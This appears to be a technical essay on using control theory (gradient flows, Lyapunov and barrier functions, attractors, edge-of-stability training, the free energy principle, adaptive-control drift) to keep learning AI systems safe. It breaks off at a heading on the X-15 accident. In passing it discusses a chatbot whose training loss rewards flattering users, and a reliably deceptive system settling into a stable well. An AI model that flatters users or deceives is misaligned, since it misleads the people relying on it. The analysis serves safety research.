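# Gradient flows, potential functions and attractors as tools for keeping adaptive AI systems safe

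## Describing an adapting system by its states and how they change

A dynamical system is anything whose condition changes over time according to a rule, such as a pendulum, a chemical reactor or a fish population. Its mathematical description consists of a list of numbers for its condition at a given moment (the state) and a law for how fast those numbers change. An AI system that continues to learn after deployment fits this description, since new data keep changing the numbers that determine its behaviour. Some researchers in control engineering and AI safety therefore picture such a system as a point moving through a space of possible systems. In this picture, keeping the system safe means keeping the point in the safe region, the part of the space where systems behave acceptably.

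Most of the tools for this kind of problem come from control theory, the branch of engineering that steers machines by measuring what they do and correcting it. These tools work well on aircraft and power converters, whose equations of motion engineers can write down. It is much less clear whether they would work on a large neural network, and the answer depends a good deal on what the state includes.

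### What changes, and how fast

In the general form that Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, uses, the law of motion is

dx/dt = f(t, x, u, w).

Here x is the state, u is the control input, which someone chooses, and w is the disturbance, which consists of random or hostile influences whose course the designer's model leaves out. From a given starting point, the state follows a path under this law through the space of states, called the trajectory.

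The mathematics does not determine which numbers belong in x. Perrier's worked example uses the adjustable parameters of a single model. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper on groups of AI agents that consult one another, uses the beliefs, rationales and decisions passing between them. Either choice is legitimate, but whatever x omits still affects the system as a disturbance.

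An adapting system also contains at least three easily confused kinds of quantity that change at different speeds. In a chatbot built on a language model, an AI system trained to continue text, what the system is doing now changes with every word, as the conversation grows and the activity inside the network changes with it. The model's parameters usually stay fixed during the conversation and change only when developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data. The objective, which is what the system is in effect optimising for, may change more slowly still. Developers can change it deliberately by rewriting the training signal, but it can also shift without anyone deciding that it should, which is called objective drift.

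Control engineers have long separated the first two. Åström (1987), in *Adaptive Control*, describes a typical adaptive regulator as two loops. The inner loop is an ordinary feedback regulator acting on an industrial process. The outer loop estimates the characteristics of the process from its response and adjusts the regulator's parameters to suit. The engineer chooses the criterion for good control beforehand, and neither loop changes it. This makes the regulator much simpler than a system whose objective can also change.

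The analysis is easier when some states change more slowly than others. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) assume "slow adaptation", meaning that the parameters vary slowly enough, relative to the process they regulate, to satisfy a calculated bound. Current AI designs build in a similar separation. In *ε-WM* (2026), a model that learns to predict how its surroundings will change, one internal state is multiplied by 0.8 at every step, so about half of any correction is gone after three steps. A second state does not decay this way. The design is intended to make a passing disturbance move mainly the short-lived state, while a lasting change also reaches the persistent one.

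The objective can go into the state as well. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) compresses alignment, the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it, into one proportion τ between 0 and 1. Written with T for the effort people put into checking the system and d for the pressure towards drift, its equation is

dτ/dt = T(1 − τ) − dτ.

Checking restores alignment in proportion to how much is missing, and drift reduces it in proportion to how much remains. The two balance at τ = T/(T + d), so the system is half aligned when they are equally strong. Without checking, τ decays exponentially towards zero. The equation assumes that T and d are constant, so it is more an illustration of how oversight and drift might trade off than a forecast.

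### A landscape with two wells

In many of these models, a potential function assigns each state a height, and the system moves downhill. *Learning Beyond Optimization* (2026), for instance, describes a fast "thinking" state that descends such a landscape, with some noise, while slower structural parameters determine the landscape's shape. If a system always moves in the direction of steepest descent, its motion is a gradient flow.

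The smallest example with anything at stake in it has one parameter, θ, and the potential

V(θ) = (θ² − 1)²/4.

The slope of V is θ³ − θ, and the flow runs against the slope:

dθ/dt = θ − θ³.

An equilibrium is a state where the system stays if nothing disturbs it, so here it is any θ that makes the right-hand side zero. Two of the three equilibria are the floors of wells, at −1 and +1, where V is 0, and the third is the hilltop between them, at 0, where V is 1/4. In each unit of time, a small deviation shrinks roughly sevenfold near either floor and grows by a factor of about 2.7 near the hilltop.

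Now call θ above 0 safe and everything else unsafe. This equation has an exact solution,

θ(t) = θ₀eᵗ / √(1 + θ₀²(e²ᵗ − 1)),

where θ₀ is the starting point, and it shows what becomes of two learners that start almost together on either side of the hilltop.

| Time | Start at 0.1 | Start at −0.1 | Height V (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.245 |
| 1 | 0.26 | −0.26 | 0.216 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.104 |
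| 3 | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.98 | −0.98 | 0.0003 |

A gap of 0.2 at the start grows to nearly 2. In the last column, the height V falls in exactly the same way on both sides, so anyone who watched only V would see two learners making identical progress. A potential that keeps falling can show that a system is settling down (a function used for that purpose is called a Lyapunov function), but it doesn't show which well people would prefer.

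The points −1 and +1 are attractors, which are states (or, in other cases, sets of states) that nearby trajectories approach and then do not leave. The basin of attraction of +1 is the set of all starting points whose trajectories end there, which in this example is every θ above 0. The basin of −1 is every θ below 0, and the hilltop at 0 belongs to neither. The safe region here coincides with the basin of the good attractor, but the two need not match in general, because the equations of motion determine the basin, while the safe region depends on what people judge acceptable.

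An attractor is where typical trajectories go. The term does not imply that anything located there pulls on them, or that the system has a purpose. According to the lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion*, evolutionary biologists once objected to the word because it suggested to them that some purpose was steering evolution.

Milnor (1985) points out in *On the Concept of Attractor* that mathematicians do not fully agree on the definition either. His own definition drops the requirement that trajectories starting near an attractor stay near it, so a system can start close to an attractor and move far away before converging to it. In one of his examples, a point moves round a circle in steps, with each step taking its angle from φ to φ + 1 − cos φ. Every trajectory converges to angle 0, so Milnor counts 0 as an attractor. Yet a point that starts at 0.1 radians moves away from 0, slowly at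 first and then faster. After 22 steps it is more than a quarter turn away, and it comes back within a quarter turn only at step 24, after going round the far side of the circle.

Gradient flow is also continuous, whereas training on a computer changes parameters in finite steps, here from θ to θ + s(θ − θ³) for some step size s. Under the flow, a learner that starts at 1.5 moves down to +1 and never comes near the edge of the safe region. With s = 0.1, the first step takes it to about 1.31, and it still ends at +1. With s = 0.9, the first step overshoots both the minimum at +1 and the hilltop at 0, landing at about −0.19, and later steps lead to −1. A safety proof about the flow therefore applies to a real learner only if its step size is also suitably bounded.

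### Arriving, and never leaving on the way

People want a learning system to end up in a good state and never pass through a bad one. Computer science has treated these as separate requirements since Leslie Lamport's work in the 1970s, calling the first liveness (something good eventually happens) and the second safety (something bad never happens). *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) applies the distinction to dynamical systems. Convergence to an attractor is an example of liveness. Safety corresponds to a region being forward invariant, which means that no trajectory starting inside the region ever leaves it.

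In the two-well example the demands are hard to tell apart, because the learner that starts at 0.1 meets both and the one that starts at −0.1 fails both. Small changes to the example separate them. If values of θ between 0.4 and 0.6 are also harmful, the learner that starts at 0.1 still converges to +1, the best state, but it is inside the harmful band from about time 1.47 to time 2.01. If the learner is instead frozen at 0.1, it stays safe but never reaches +1.

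Safety and liveness also differ in what evidence can show that they have been violated. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (Takayama, Iovine and colleagues, 2026) describes this difference using finite stretches of a trajectory. A finite stretch is enough to violate safety, and nothing afterwards can repair the violation. Liveness can't be violated in a finite stretch, because a system that has not yet reached its target may still reach it. For an AI system whose worst errors are irreversible, this asymmetry seems to me reason enough to put safety first. A record of steady improvement is evidence about liveness, but it doesn't show which states the system will pass through next.

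Engineers sometimes give the two jobs to different parts of a system. The test case of Takayama and colleagues is an energy store that combines a battery with a supercapacitor, which charges and discharges very quickly. The supercapacitor absorbs sudden disturbances to keep the system within its limits, while the battery slowly brings the stored energy towards its target level. When disturbances never stop, a system generally cannot converge exactly to its target, so it is required only to come within a set tolerance of the target in finite time and stay there.

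Forward invariance is also limited, because its usefulness depends on the region the system stays in. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* proves that the interval from 0 to 1 is forward invariant for its alignment measure τ. The proof is correct, but it shows only that τ, which is a proportion, stays between 0 and 1. It also holds when nobody checks the system and τ is falling towards zero.

Ames and colleagues say that control theory has given far more attention to liveness than to safety. They offer barrier functions, which limit motion near the edge of a safe region, as the missing counterpart to Lyapunov functions. Adaptive control, however, has had to address both liveness and safety. According to *Regret Analysis* (2025), designers of adaptive controllers must prove that every changing state and parameter stays bounded, and that the error shrinks towards zero or at least to within a limited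 range. Researchers on online learning, where a program updates its predictions as data arrive, worry less about boundedness because the incoming data do not depend on the program's own estimates. That protection does not extend to an AI agent whose actions affect what it learns from next.

### Who describes AI alignment this way

Perrier argues that too much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise or compare. Control theory, he says, would supply explicit models of how a system changes and explicit conditions under which a correction works. In his example, the state is a model's parameters. Each training step subtracts a chosen update and adds random noise. A behaviour score, such as a measure of toxic language, is a weighted sum of the parameters plus more noise. A controller estimates the parameters from this score and uses the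 estimate to try to keep the score near a target. The optimal controller for this set-up is a textbook result, but the set-up assumes that the weights in the sum are known and that everything is linear. Perrier acknowledges that real models have billions of parameters and highly nonlinear behaviour, but argues that control theory has methods built for uncertainty and that even approximate models can yield useful safety bounds. This is fair, but a bound derived from an approximate model still needs some estimate of that model's error before it applies to the real one.

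Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, use the same vocabulary to argue about what alignment should aim for. They say most current work pushes systems away from bad attractors such as manipulation, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This leaves a wide middle zone of behaviour that is merely "not-unsafe", much like the learner frozen at 0.1. They want research to also identify good attractors, which are stable patterns of behaviour that help people flourish, and to move systems towards them. They expect such attractors to avoid harm intrinsically. The harmful band between 0.4 and 0.6 gives reason to doubt this, because a system can pass through harmful states on its way to a good attractor. Their landscape is also a drawing of an abstract space of behaviour without an equation of motion, so it cannot yet be used to find where any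 basin ends.

A third argument is that a good starting point is not enough. *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025) is a blog post about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly produces better versions of itself. It compares hoping to give such a system exactly the right values at the start to launching a rocket at Mars with no means of steering, so that tiny errors at launch grow into misses of millions of kilometres. Spacecraft reach Mars because they measure and correct their deviations, and the post proposes doing the same with a changing AI by testing it often and retraining it whenever it leaves the aligned region. In a comment on the post at the forum LessWrong, one reader replied that rocket engineers know the relevant physics, whereas nobody knows the physics of self-improvement. The commenter thought control theory is "a framework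 at best" until somebody does.

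## Potential functions: what they prove and which systems have one

An engineer can sometimes prove that a system will settle down without solving its equations of motion. The method, which the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892, requires a function V that assigns a number to each state, and a check that V never increases as the system moves. The check uses the law of motion at each state separately, so it doesn't require computing trajectories. But the engineer must know that law, so the method doesn't answer the complaint that nobody knows the laws governing self-improvement.

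### Lyapunov's theorem

Take a system dx/dt = f(x) with an equilibrium x\*, and a region D around that equilibrium. Suppose V is zero at x\* and positive everywhere else in D. By the chain rule, V changes along a trajectory at the rate

dV/dt = ∇V · f(x),

where the gradient ∇V is the list of V's slopes in each direction. *Metriplectic relaxation to equilibria* (2025) gives the theorem in two strengths. If dV/dt is never positive in D, then x\* is stable, which means that a trajectory stays as close to x\* as anyone likes, provided it starts close enough. If dV/dt is negative everywhere in D except at x\*, nearby trajectories also converge to x\*.

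Stability follows from the values of V on a small sphere around x\* inside D. V is positive everywhere on the sphere, so it has a lowest value m there that is above zero. V is zero at x\*, so it is below m at every point close enough to x\*. A trajectory that starts that close can never cross the sphere, because V would have to rise to at least m. The trajectory also converges to x\*. V keeps falling along it but cannot go below zero, so V approaches a limit. If that limit were above zero, the trajectory would remain some distance from x\*, where V falls at no less than some fixed rate, and V would drop below zero in finite time. The limit must therefore be zero, and the trajectory must approach x\*, the only point in D where V is zero.

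The same reasoning covers regions much larger than a small sphere, which is what matters most for safety. Suppose that, for some number c, the set of states with V at most c is bounded and lies wholly inside the area where V decreases. A trajectory that starts in this set can't leave it, because V would have to rise above c. Every such set is therefore forward invariant. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) proves the same result for systems that move in steps by noting that if V is at most c before a step, and the step lowers V, then V is at most c after it.

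In the two-well landscape of the previous section, for example, the region around the good well where V is at most 0.1 runs from about 0.61 to 1.28. A learner that starts in that interval and follows the flow never enters the harmful band between 0.4 and 0.6.

Gradient flow comes with a suitable V already attached. Putting f = −∇V into the formula above gives

dV/dt = −|∇V|².

The right-hand side is the negative of a square, so it is never positive. It is zero only where the slope is zero, and those points are the equilibria. The potential is therefore a Lyapunov function around any isolated minimum, a fact that *Adaptive Susceptibility and Heterogeneity in Contagion Models on Networks* (2019) lists among the properties of gradient systems.

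For other systems, someone has to find V. Converse Lyapunov theorems guarantee that one exists whenever an equilibrium of a smooth system is stable and attracts its surroundings, but they give no practical way to construct it. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) points out that some very simple systems converge from every starting point but have no polynomial Lyapunov function. The paper's method trains a neural network to serve as V and adjusts the controller at the same time. A separate program then searches for states where Lyapunov's conditions fail and adds any it finds to the training data. The procedure ends when the program proves that no failures remain outside a tiny ball around the equilibrium, which it excludes for numerical reasons. This worked for tasks such as landing a drone and balancing a jointed robot.

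In the worst case, however, the computation this search needs grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Richards and colleagues describe a check that needs less computation. It tests a finite grid of states, with a safety margin for how much the change in V can vary between neighbouring grid points. With ten grid points per variable, a pendulum, with its two state variables, needs 100 checks, while a system with a hundred variables needs 10¹⁰⁰. This makes the method impractical for a language model with billions of parameters, so for large networks the training loss is usually the only available candidate for V.

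### A falling loss and an unsafe system

The training loss is a measure of error on the training task, and training tries to reduce it. Whether harm falls along with it is a separate matter. Write h for the amount of harm at a given state. Under gradient flow on a loss V, harm changes at the rate

dh/dt = −∇h · ∇V.

Harm falls only where the two gradients point broadly the same way. Suppose x is the accuracy of a chatbot's answers, y is how much it flatters its users, and both raise the ratings it gets, so that its loss is V = (2 − x − y)²/2. A chatbot that starts at x = 0, y = 0 increases both at the same rate and ends at x = 1, y = 1. Its loss falls steadily to zero, but half of that fall comes from more flattery. The loss is also zero everywhere else on the line x + y = 2, including the point x = 2, y = 0, where there is no flattery. A different starting point would have led there, but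 the loss does not favour that point over any other on the line.

This would change if someone proved that harm is never more than k times the loss. Harm could then never exceed k times the initial loss, because the loss never rises. Proving that inequality would be the hard part, and no one has done it for the harms that worry people most in language models.

A true Lyapunov function does not rule out harm on the way either. Chang and colleagues warn that a system may stray arbitrarily far before it comes back. A two-variable example shows how:

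dx/dt = −x + 100y,  dy/dt = −y.

From x = 0, y = 1, the solution is x = 100te⁻ᵗ. Both variables converge to zero, but x first climbs to nearly 37 at t = 1 and doesn't fall below 0.05 until about t = 10. The function V = x² + 5000y² decreases along every trajectory, so the theorem applies.

The invariant set protects people here, rather than the convergence. If any x beyond 1 is harmful, the set where V is at most 1 is harmless and forward invariant. It is also very thin. When x is 0, it includes values of y only up to about 0.014, while the true safe limit is about 0.027, so the certificate excludes roughly half of the safe starting points on that line. A better-shaped V would exclude fewer. Richards and colleagues train theirs for this purpose, fitting its level sets to the region from which the system actually returns.

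### Flows that are not gradient flows

The example above cannot be a gradient flow. In a linear gradient flow, the distance to a stable equilibrium shrinks at every moment, so the excursion in x could not have happened.

The Jacobian matrix of a flow dx/dt = f(x) has the partial derivative of fᵢ with respect to xⱼ in row i and column j. This entry measures how strongly variable j pushes variable i. If the flow is a gradient flow, f = −∇V, then each entry is minus a second derivative of V. The order of differentiation makes no difference, so the Jacobian is symmetric, which means that any two variables push each other equally hard. Conversely, in a region without holes, every flow with a symmetric Jacobian is a gradient flow. A flow in one variable always passes this test, so one-parameter examples can give the impression that every system has a potential function. The example above fails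 the test because y pushes x with strength 100 and x does not push y at all.

Symmetry also rules out circling near an equilibrium, because a symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues and rotation needs complex ones. Two learners with opposed interests circle for exactly this reason. Let one adjust x to make the product xy smaller while the other adjusts y to make it larger, each following its own gradient. Then

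dx/dt = −y,  dy/dt = x.

The pushes are −1 and +1, so the matrix is not symmetric. The solution moves round a circle, returning to its starting point every 2π units of time. No potential can keep falling along this path, because it would have to return to its original value after each lap. Each learner follows gradient descent or ascent on its own variable, but their combined motion does not descend any potential.

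The function x² + y² is still useful because it stays constant, which proves by the weaker half of Lyapunov's theorem that the pair never drifts away. Adding a little friction gives dx/dt = −y − x/10 and dy/dt = x − y/10. Then x² + y² falls at a rate of one fifth of its current value per unit of time, and the pair spirals in to the origin. So x² + y² is a Lyapunov function for the system with friction, although that system is not a gradient flow either. Training with momentum, where each update carries over part of the previous one, is similar. In the continuous version with friction, the loss can rise for a while, as a ball can roll up the far side of a valley, but the loss plus the kinetic energy never rises.

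*A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* shows that, under mild conditions, gradient flows, systems with a Lyapunov function and systems that conserve some quantity can all be written in one form, in which a matrix multiplies ∇V. The matrix determines how much of the motion lowers V and how much leaves it unchanged. Anyone whose safety argument relies on "the system moves downhill" should therefore state whether all of the motion is descent or only part of it. Pure descent is a strong assumption when several learners interact or when a learner's adversary is also learning.

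### Training moves in steps

The more sharply the landscape curves, the smaller the steps of real training must be for V to keep falling. The simplest case is the bowl V = Lθ²/2, where L is its curvature. The slope is Lθ, so a step of size s takes θ to (1 − sL)θ and multiplies V by (1 − sL)². If s is below 2/L, this factor is less than 1 and V falls. At s = 2/L the learner alternates between θ and −θ forever, and above 2/L each step is longer than the last and V rises without limit. By contrast, the two circling learners move outward at any step size, however small. At s = 0.1, their distance from the centre doubles about every 140 steps.

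Numerical analysts have built step rules that avoid this problem. *Numerical methods that preserve a Lyapunov function for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) develops methods that keep V decreasing when V is known explicitly. Ordinary neural network training doesn't use such rules.

In *The Map Behind the Flow*, Hofmann (2026) worked out how fixed steps behave on the two-well potential at every step size. Both wells have curvature 2 at the bottom, so the step-size limit 2/L is 1.

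| Step size | What a learner near a well does |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.828 | Settles, and V falls at every step |
| 0.828 to 1 | Settles, but V can rise on some steps |
| 1 to 1.236 | Alternates between two points in the same well |
| 1.236 to 1.598 | Cycles among 4, 8, 16 points and so on, then (from about 1.302) moves mostly chaotically within the well |
| 1.598 to 2 | Can cross into the other well |
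| Above 2 | Escapes to infinity from almost every start |

A learner can overshoot into the unsafe well, as in the previous section, even at step sizes where V always falls. With a step size of 0.5, a learner that starts at θ = 2 lands on −1 in one step, and V drops from 2.25 to 0. The invariance of the set where V is at most 2.25 doesn't prevent this, because that set contains both wells.

The other is that a learner can stay in a region even when V does not fall. At step size 1.5, a learner that starts at 0.5 never settles, but it never leaves the range from about 0.23 to 1.24, so it stays out of the unsafe well. For a system that moves in steps, proving that V falls and proving that the system stays in a region therefore require separate arguments.

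Real networks typically train close to the limit. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks on small image datasets, using all the data at every step. They tracked the sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss in its most sharply curved direction. It rose until it reached 2 divided by the step size, then hovered there or just above. In one run with a step size of 0.01, the sharpness passed the limit of 200, the parameters began to swing with growing amplitude, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. The bowl model predicts that the run would then diverge, but the loss kept falling over the long run, with many short rises. Small enough steps avoid this behavior but can be impractical. For one standard image network, training in almost continuous time took the sharpness from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so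 its steps would have had to stay below 0.0009.

The explanation came from looking one order beyond the bowl. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, build on earlier work showing that the swings themselves reduce the sharpness. When the parameters are a distance z to one side of their average position, along the most sharply curved direction, the gradient there contains an extra term, ½z² times the gradient of the sharpness S. Because z is squared, swings to the left and to the right both push towards flatter ground, and the bigger the swing, the harder the push. The sharpness falls back below the limit and the swings die down, until the sharpness starts to climb again. Averaging over the swings gives a smooth motion,

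dθ/dt = −s(∇V + ½σ²∇S),

where σ² is the average squared size of a swing, set at whatever value keeps S from passing 2/s. The loss falls steadily along this averaged path, so it is a Lyapunov function for the average even though it isn't one for the learner. The derivation is informal, but the predicted paths stayed close to the real ones in a range of networks. A guarantee built on it would cover where the learner is on average, and would still need an allowance for the swings, during which the learner visits states that are not on the path.

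A later paper, *Edge Flow* (2026), offers a continuous-time model that reproduces the loss spikes and the oscillating sharpness instead of averaging them out. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the limit from a function of two consecutive states, whereas Lyapunov's method would use a function of one state. *The Road Taken* (2026) reports that several optimisers deviate systematically from their predicted limits when training a small network, and it proposes a corrected formula that removes most of the discrepancy. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), the sharpness climbs only if the level at which it would stabilise is above its starting level.

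These results extend beyond small image models. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 training runs of language models with between 43 million and 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, it replaced the true loss with a local quadratic approximation and simulated training on that at a range of step sizes. The approximation curved slightly downwards in some directions, which made the simulation diverge at any step size, although real training did not. With that effect removed, the simulation still diverged at many checkpoints once the step size was slightly larger than the one actually in use, so these models were also training at the edge of stability.

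The edge was common, but it disappeared when the developers' schedule cut the step size far enough or when each step averaged over too few examples. Developers often fine-tune with small steps, so the flow picture may describe fine-tuning better than the original training, though Cai and colleagues did not test this. In early training, a stability proof based on the local bowl would have rejected runs that were going well. Such false alarms err on the side of caution, but engineers who get used to ignoring them may also ignore a real warning.

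### The free energy principle

In each case so far, V came from a designer or from a training loss. The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed since the mid-2000s, offers a potential for nearly anything that persists. Watch a noisy system for long enough that the share of time it spends in each state settles down, and let p be that long-run distribution. The potential is −ln p, known as the surprisal, which is low in states the system often occupies and high in states it rarely does. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, write the motion as

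dx/dt = −Γ∇(−ln p) + Q∇(−ln p) + noise,

with a correction term if Q varies from state to state. Γ is the strength of the noise, and its term is a descent towards more probable states. The matrix Q is antisymmetric (swapping rows and columns reverses its sign), so its term moves the system along contours of equal probability without going up or down.

The spiralling pair of learners fits this exactly if each receives some noise. Their long-run distribution is a round hump centred on the origin, and −ln p is a multiple of x² + y² plus a constant. Friction produces the descent, and the learners' opposed interests produce the circulation. A gradient flow with noise has no circulation, and its −ln p equals V/Γ plus a constant. An observer could therefore recover the shape of the whole landscape just from where the system spends its time.

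The principle also divides the variables into those inside the system, those outside it, and a boundary between them called a Markov blanket, chosen so that inside and outside are statistically independent once the boundary is known. According to the principle, the internal states then appear to infer what is happening outside, because their average motion descends variational free energy, which is an upper limit on the surprisal. On this reading, a cell, a brain or an AI system acts as if it held beliefs about its environment and kept revising them.

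Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found several errors in the original argument. Different papers had defined the Markov blanket in two ways, and neither definition implies the other. A counterexample shows that the motion of the internal states cannot, in general, be expressed through their own gradients alone. The lemma that introduces free energy is false as stated, and even where it holds, it does not justify interpreting this motion as inference. They also object to the starting formula because its derivation assumes Gaussian, memoryless noise and because it treats Γ and Q as constants, although they can vary in nonlinear systems. They add that these problems do not rule out the general ideas or affect work that simply builds an agent to minimise free energy.

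In their reply, *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) accepted that some of these points were correct and that early papers had left a condition unstated. They said the principle covers only systems in which the blanket arises from sparse connections, with no circulation linking the internal and active states to the external and sensory ones. The counterexamples lie outside that class. They also denied that the starting formula is limited to linear systems, and the 2022 version supports them because its correction term allows Q to vary. With that term, however, the noise-free motion need not descend −ln p everywhere, so −ln p is not guaranteed to be a Lyapunov function.

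*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) examines the size of the remaining class using the simplest systems that could qualify, linear ones with weak connections and noise. The conditions held only in a very narrow range of parameters, and required a symmetry between perception and action that living things do not usually have. The paper also finds a gap in the argument even where the conditions hold. The argument takes the average motion at a given boundary state, over every history that could have led there, and treats it as the way the average state moves. These differ because what a system does next depends on its history. The paper compares this to evolution, where knowing that "the population maximises fitness on average" tells a biologist very little about what one animal will do.

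The replies to this critique conceded much of the mathematics. Heins (2022), in *Particular flows and attracting sets*, agreed that internal states do not in general follow the free energy gradient, but used a three-variable example to show that they do in a wider class of systems than the critique had allowed. In the example, it is enough that no circulation links the outside to the boundary. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, called the critics' derivations largely correct but not fatal. He accepted that the state-based version is the wrong tool for certain simple systems and conjectured that a path-based version would do better. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, argued that the critique had misread how surprisal and free energy relate, especially where their minima lie. On balance, the critics seem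 to have shown that the inference reading needs special conditions, though the replies suggest these are less rare than the critics thought.

Most of that dispute can be set aside when the question is safety, because the attractive part for safety is the earlier and less contested claim that a steady system descends −ln p. This claim would be valuable if it gave every AI system a Lyapunov function automatically, but the potential only describes what the system already does. For a system that spends 90% of its time in a harmful state and 10% in a harmless one, −ln p is about 0.1 for the harmful state and 2.3 for the harmless one, so "downhill" means towards harm. A reliably deceptive system has as good a potential as a reliably honest one, and a deeper well if it is more consistent. Friston and colleagues themselves call the principle almost a tautology and compare it to the principle of least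 action in physics, which does not explain how to throw a ball.

*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) explains that the theory assumes a steady distribution exists and does not explain how a system reaches it. An AI system that is still learning, or whose users keep changing, may have no such distribution. To estimate −ln p for a dangerous state, an observer also has to see the system visit that state often enough to measure its frequency.

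The formula is more useful in reverse. A designer can first choose a p that puts almost all of its weight on acceptable states, then build a system whose motion has that p as its long-run distribution. The potential then encodes the designer's preference. Friston, Da Costa and Parr describe engineering systems along these lines. Noise still makes the system spend some time in every state it can reach. If p gives harmful states a total probability of one in a million, a system in constant use will spend about half a minute of each year in them.

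## Lessons from adaptive control: learning rules that follow a gradient and become unstable

Adaptive control deals with machines whose equations of motion are partly unknown, so the controller has to adjust itself while it works. An early example is the homeostat, an electrical machine that the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built in 1948 to keep a few key variables within limits. Whenever a variable went out of its limits, the machine changed its internal connections at random until the variables came back. This method needs neither a model nor a gradient, but the machine has to try bad configurations to find a good one, which is harmless on a laboratory bench but could destroy an aircraft.

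Adaptive control grew out of work on autopilots for fast aircraft, according to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021). These aircraft fly in such varied conditions that fixed autopilot settings may suit only a small part of their range.

### The MIT rule

In 1958 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed comparing the aircraft's output with that of a reference model, a mathematical description of how the aircraft ought to respond. The difference is the tracking error e. The MIT rule adjusts a parameter θ of the controller by

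dθ/dt = −k·e·∇e,

where ∇e is the slope of the error with respect to θ, and k sets the speed of adjustment. Since e·∇e is the gradient of e²/2, the rule is steepest descent on the squared error, much like the training of a neural network.

The rule assumes that the error shows the effect of an adjustment at once. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, engineers soon realised that it could become unstable, especially with enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter. To see why, suppose the output is a constant command r multiplied by θ, but with a delay T, and let θ\* be the right setting. The rule then becomes

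dθ/dt = −kr²(θ(t − T) − θ\*).

Without the delay, θ approaches θ\* however large k is, but with the delay it converges only if kr²T is below π/2, or about 1.57. At that value θ swings around θ\* forever, with each correction a quarter of a cycle late, and above it the swings grow. Because r is squared, doubling the command cuts the largest safe k to a quarter, so a rule tuned in gentle flight could become unstable in a sharp manoeuvre, where the commands are larger.

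The delay also makes the motion depend on the value of θ a time T earlier. The current θ alone therefore no longer describes the system's state, and e²/2 is no longer a potential that the system must descend.

### Choosing the Lyapunov function first

In the 1960s several engineers reversed the order of work. They chose a Lyapunov function and derived the learning rule from it. One equation is enough to show the method:

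dx/dt = ax + u.

Here x is a deviation that the controller should remove, and a is an unknown constant. If a is positive, the deviation grows by itself. The controller pushes back with u = −kx, where k now stands for the feedback gain, the strength of the push. Any fixed k above a would work, but the engineer doesn't know a, so the gain adjusts itself by

dk/dt = γx²,

where γ is the speed of learning. Now take V = x²/2 + (k − k\*)²/(2γ), where k\* is any fixed number above a. Along a trajectory,

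dV/dt = (a − k)x² + (k − k\*)x² = −(k\* − a)x².

The learning rule is chosen so that the terms in k cancel. V never rises, so x and k stay bounded. V also cannot fall below zero, so x² adds up to a finite total over all time, and x goes to zero. The numbers a and k\* appear only in the proof, so the controller works without them.

This argument does not require k to reach a "correct" value. The quantity γx² + (k − a)² stays constant along every trajectory, so k ends at a + √(γx₀² + (k₀ − a)²), where x₀ and k₀ are the starting values. With a = γ = 1 and k₀ = 0, the final gain is about 2.4 if x starts at 1, and about 4.2 if x starts at 3. The final gain is high enough, but it does not reveal the value of a. The same constant quantity also determines how far x strays. With the same a, γ and k₀, if x starts at 0.1, it climbs to about 1 before the gain is high enough to bring it back down.

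The proof also requires the engineer to know which way u pushes, since with the opposite sign every rise in k would make x grow faster. And k must enter the equation linearly, or the terms would not cancel. The linearity condition is a serious obstacle for neural networks. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that several stability proofs for neural-network controllers assume that only the weights of the outermost layer are adjusted, and that very few results cover learning in the hidden layers.

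### Drift under a constant disturbance

Now add a constant disturbance d, such as a steady crosswind:

dx/dt = (a − k)x + d.

V now changes at the rate −(k\* − a)x² + xd, which is positive when x lies between 0 and d/(k\* − a). The guarantee therefore fails where the error is small. Once k is large, x stays close to d/(k − a). Putting this into the learning rule gives dk/dt ≈ γd²/(k − a)², and therefore

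k ≈ a + ∛(3γd²t).

The gain k grows without limit, though ever more slowly, because x never reaches zero and the rule can't lower k. With a, γ and d all equal to 1, k is about 15 at time 1,000 while x has shrunk to about 0.07, so the controller would seem to keep improving to anyone who watched only x.

In this equation a high gain does no harm. In a real machine, though, the command passes through valves, motors and flexible structures. Engineers often leave the responses of these parts out of the model because they settle quickly. Suppose the command passes through two such stages, each with a lag of 0.1. The loop is then stable only if k is below 16.2. At that gain the two stages delay each correction by almost a quarter of a cycle, which is enough to keep x oscillating indefinitely. k drifts up to this limit at a time of about 1,200. After that x grows, which makes k rise faster. A disturbance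 a tenth as strong also brings k to the limit, but takes a hundred times as long.

### The X-15 accident

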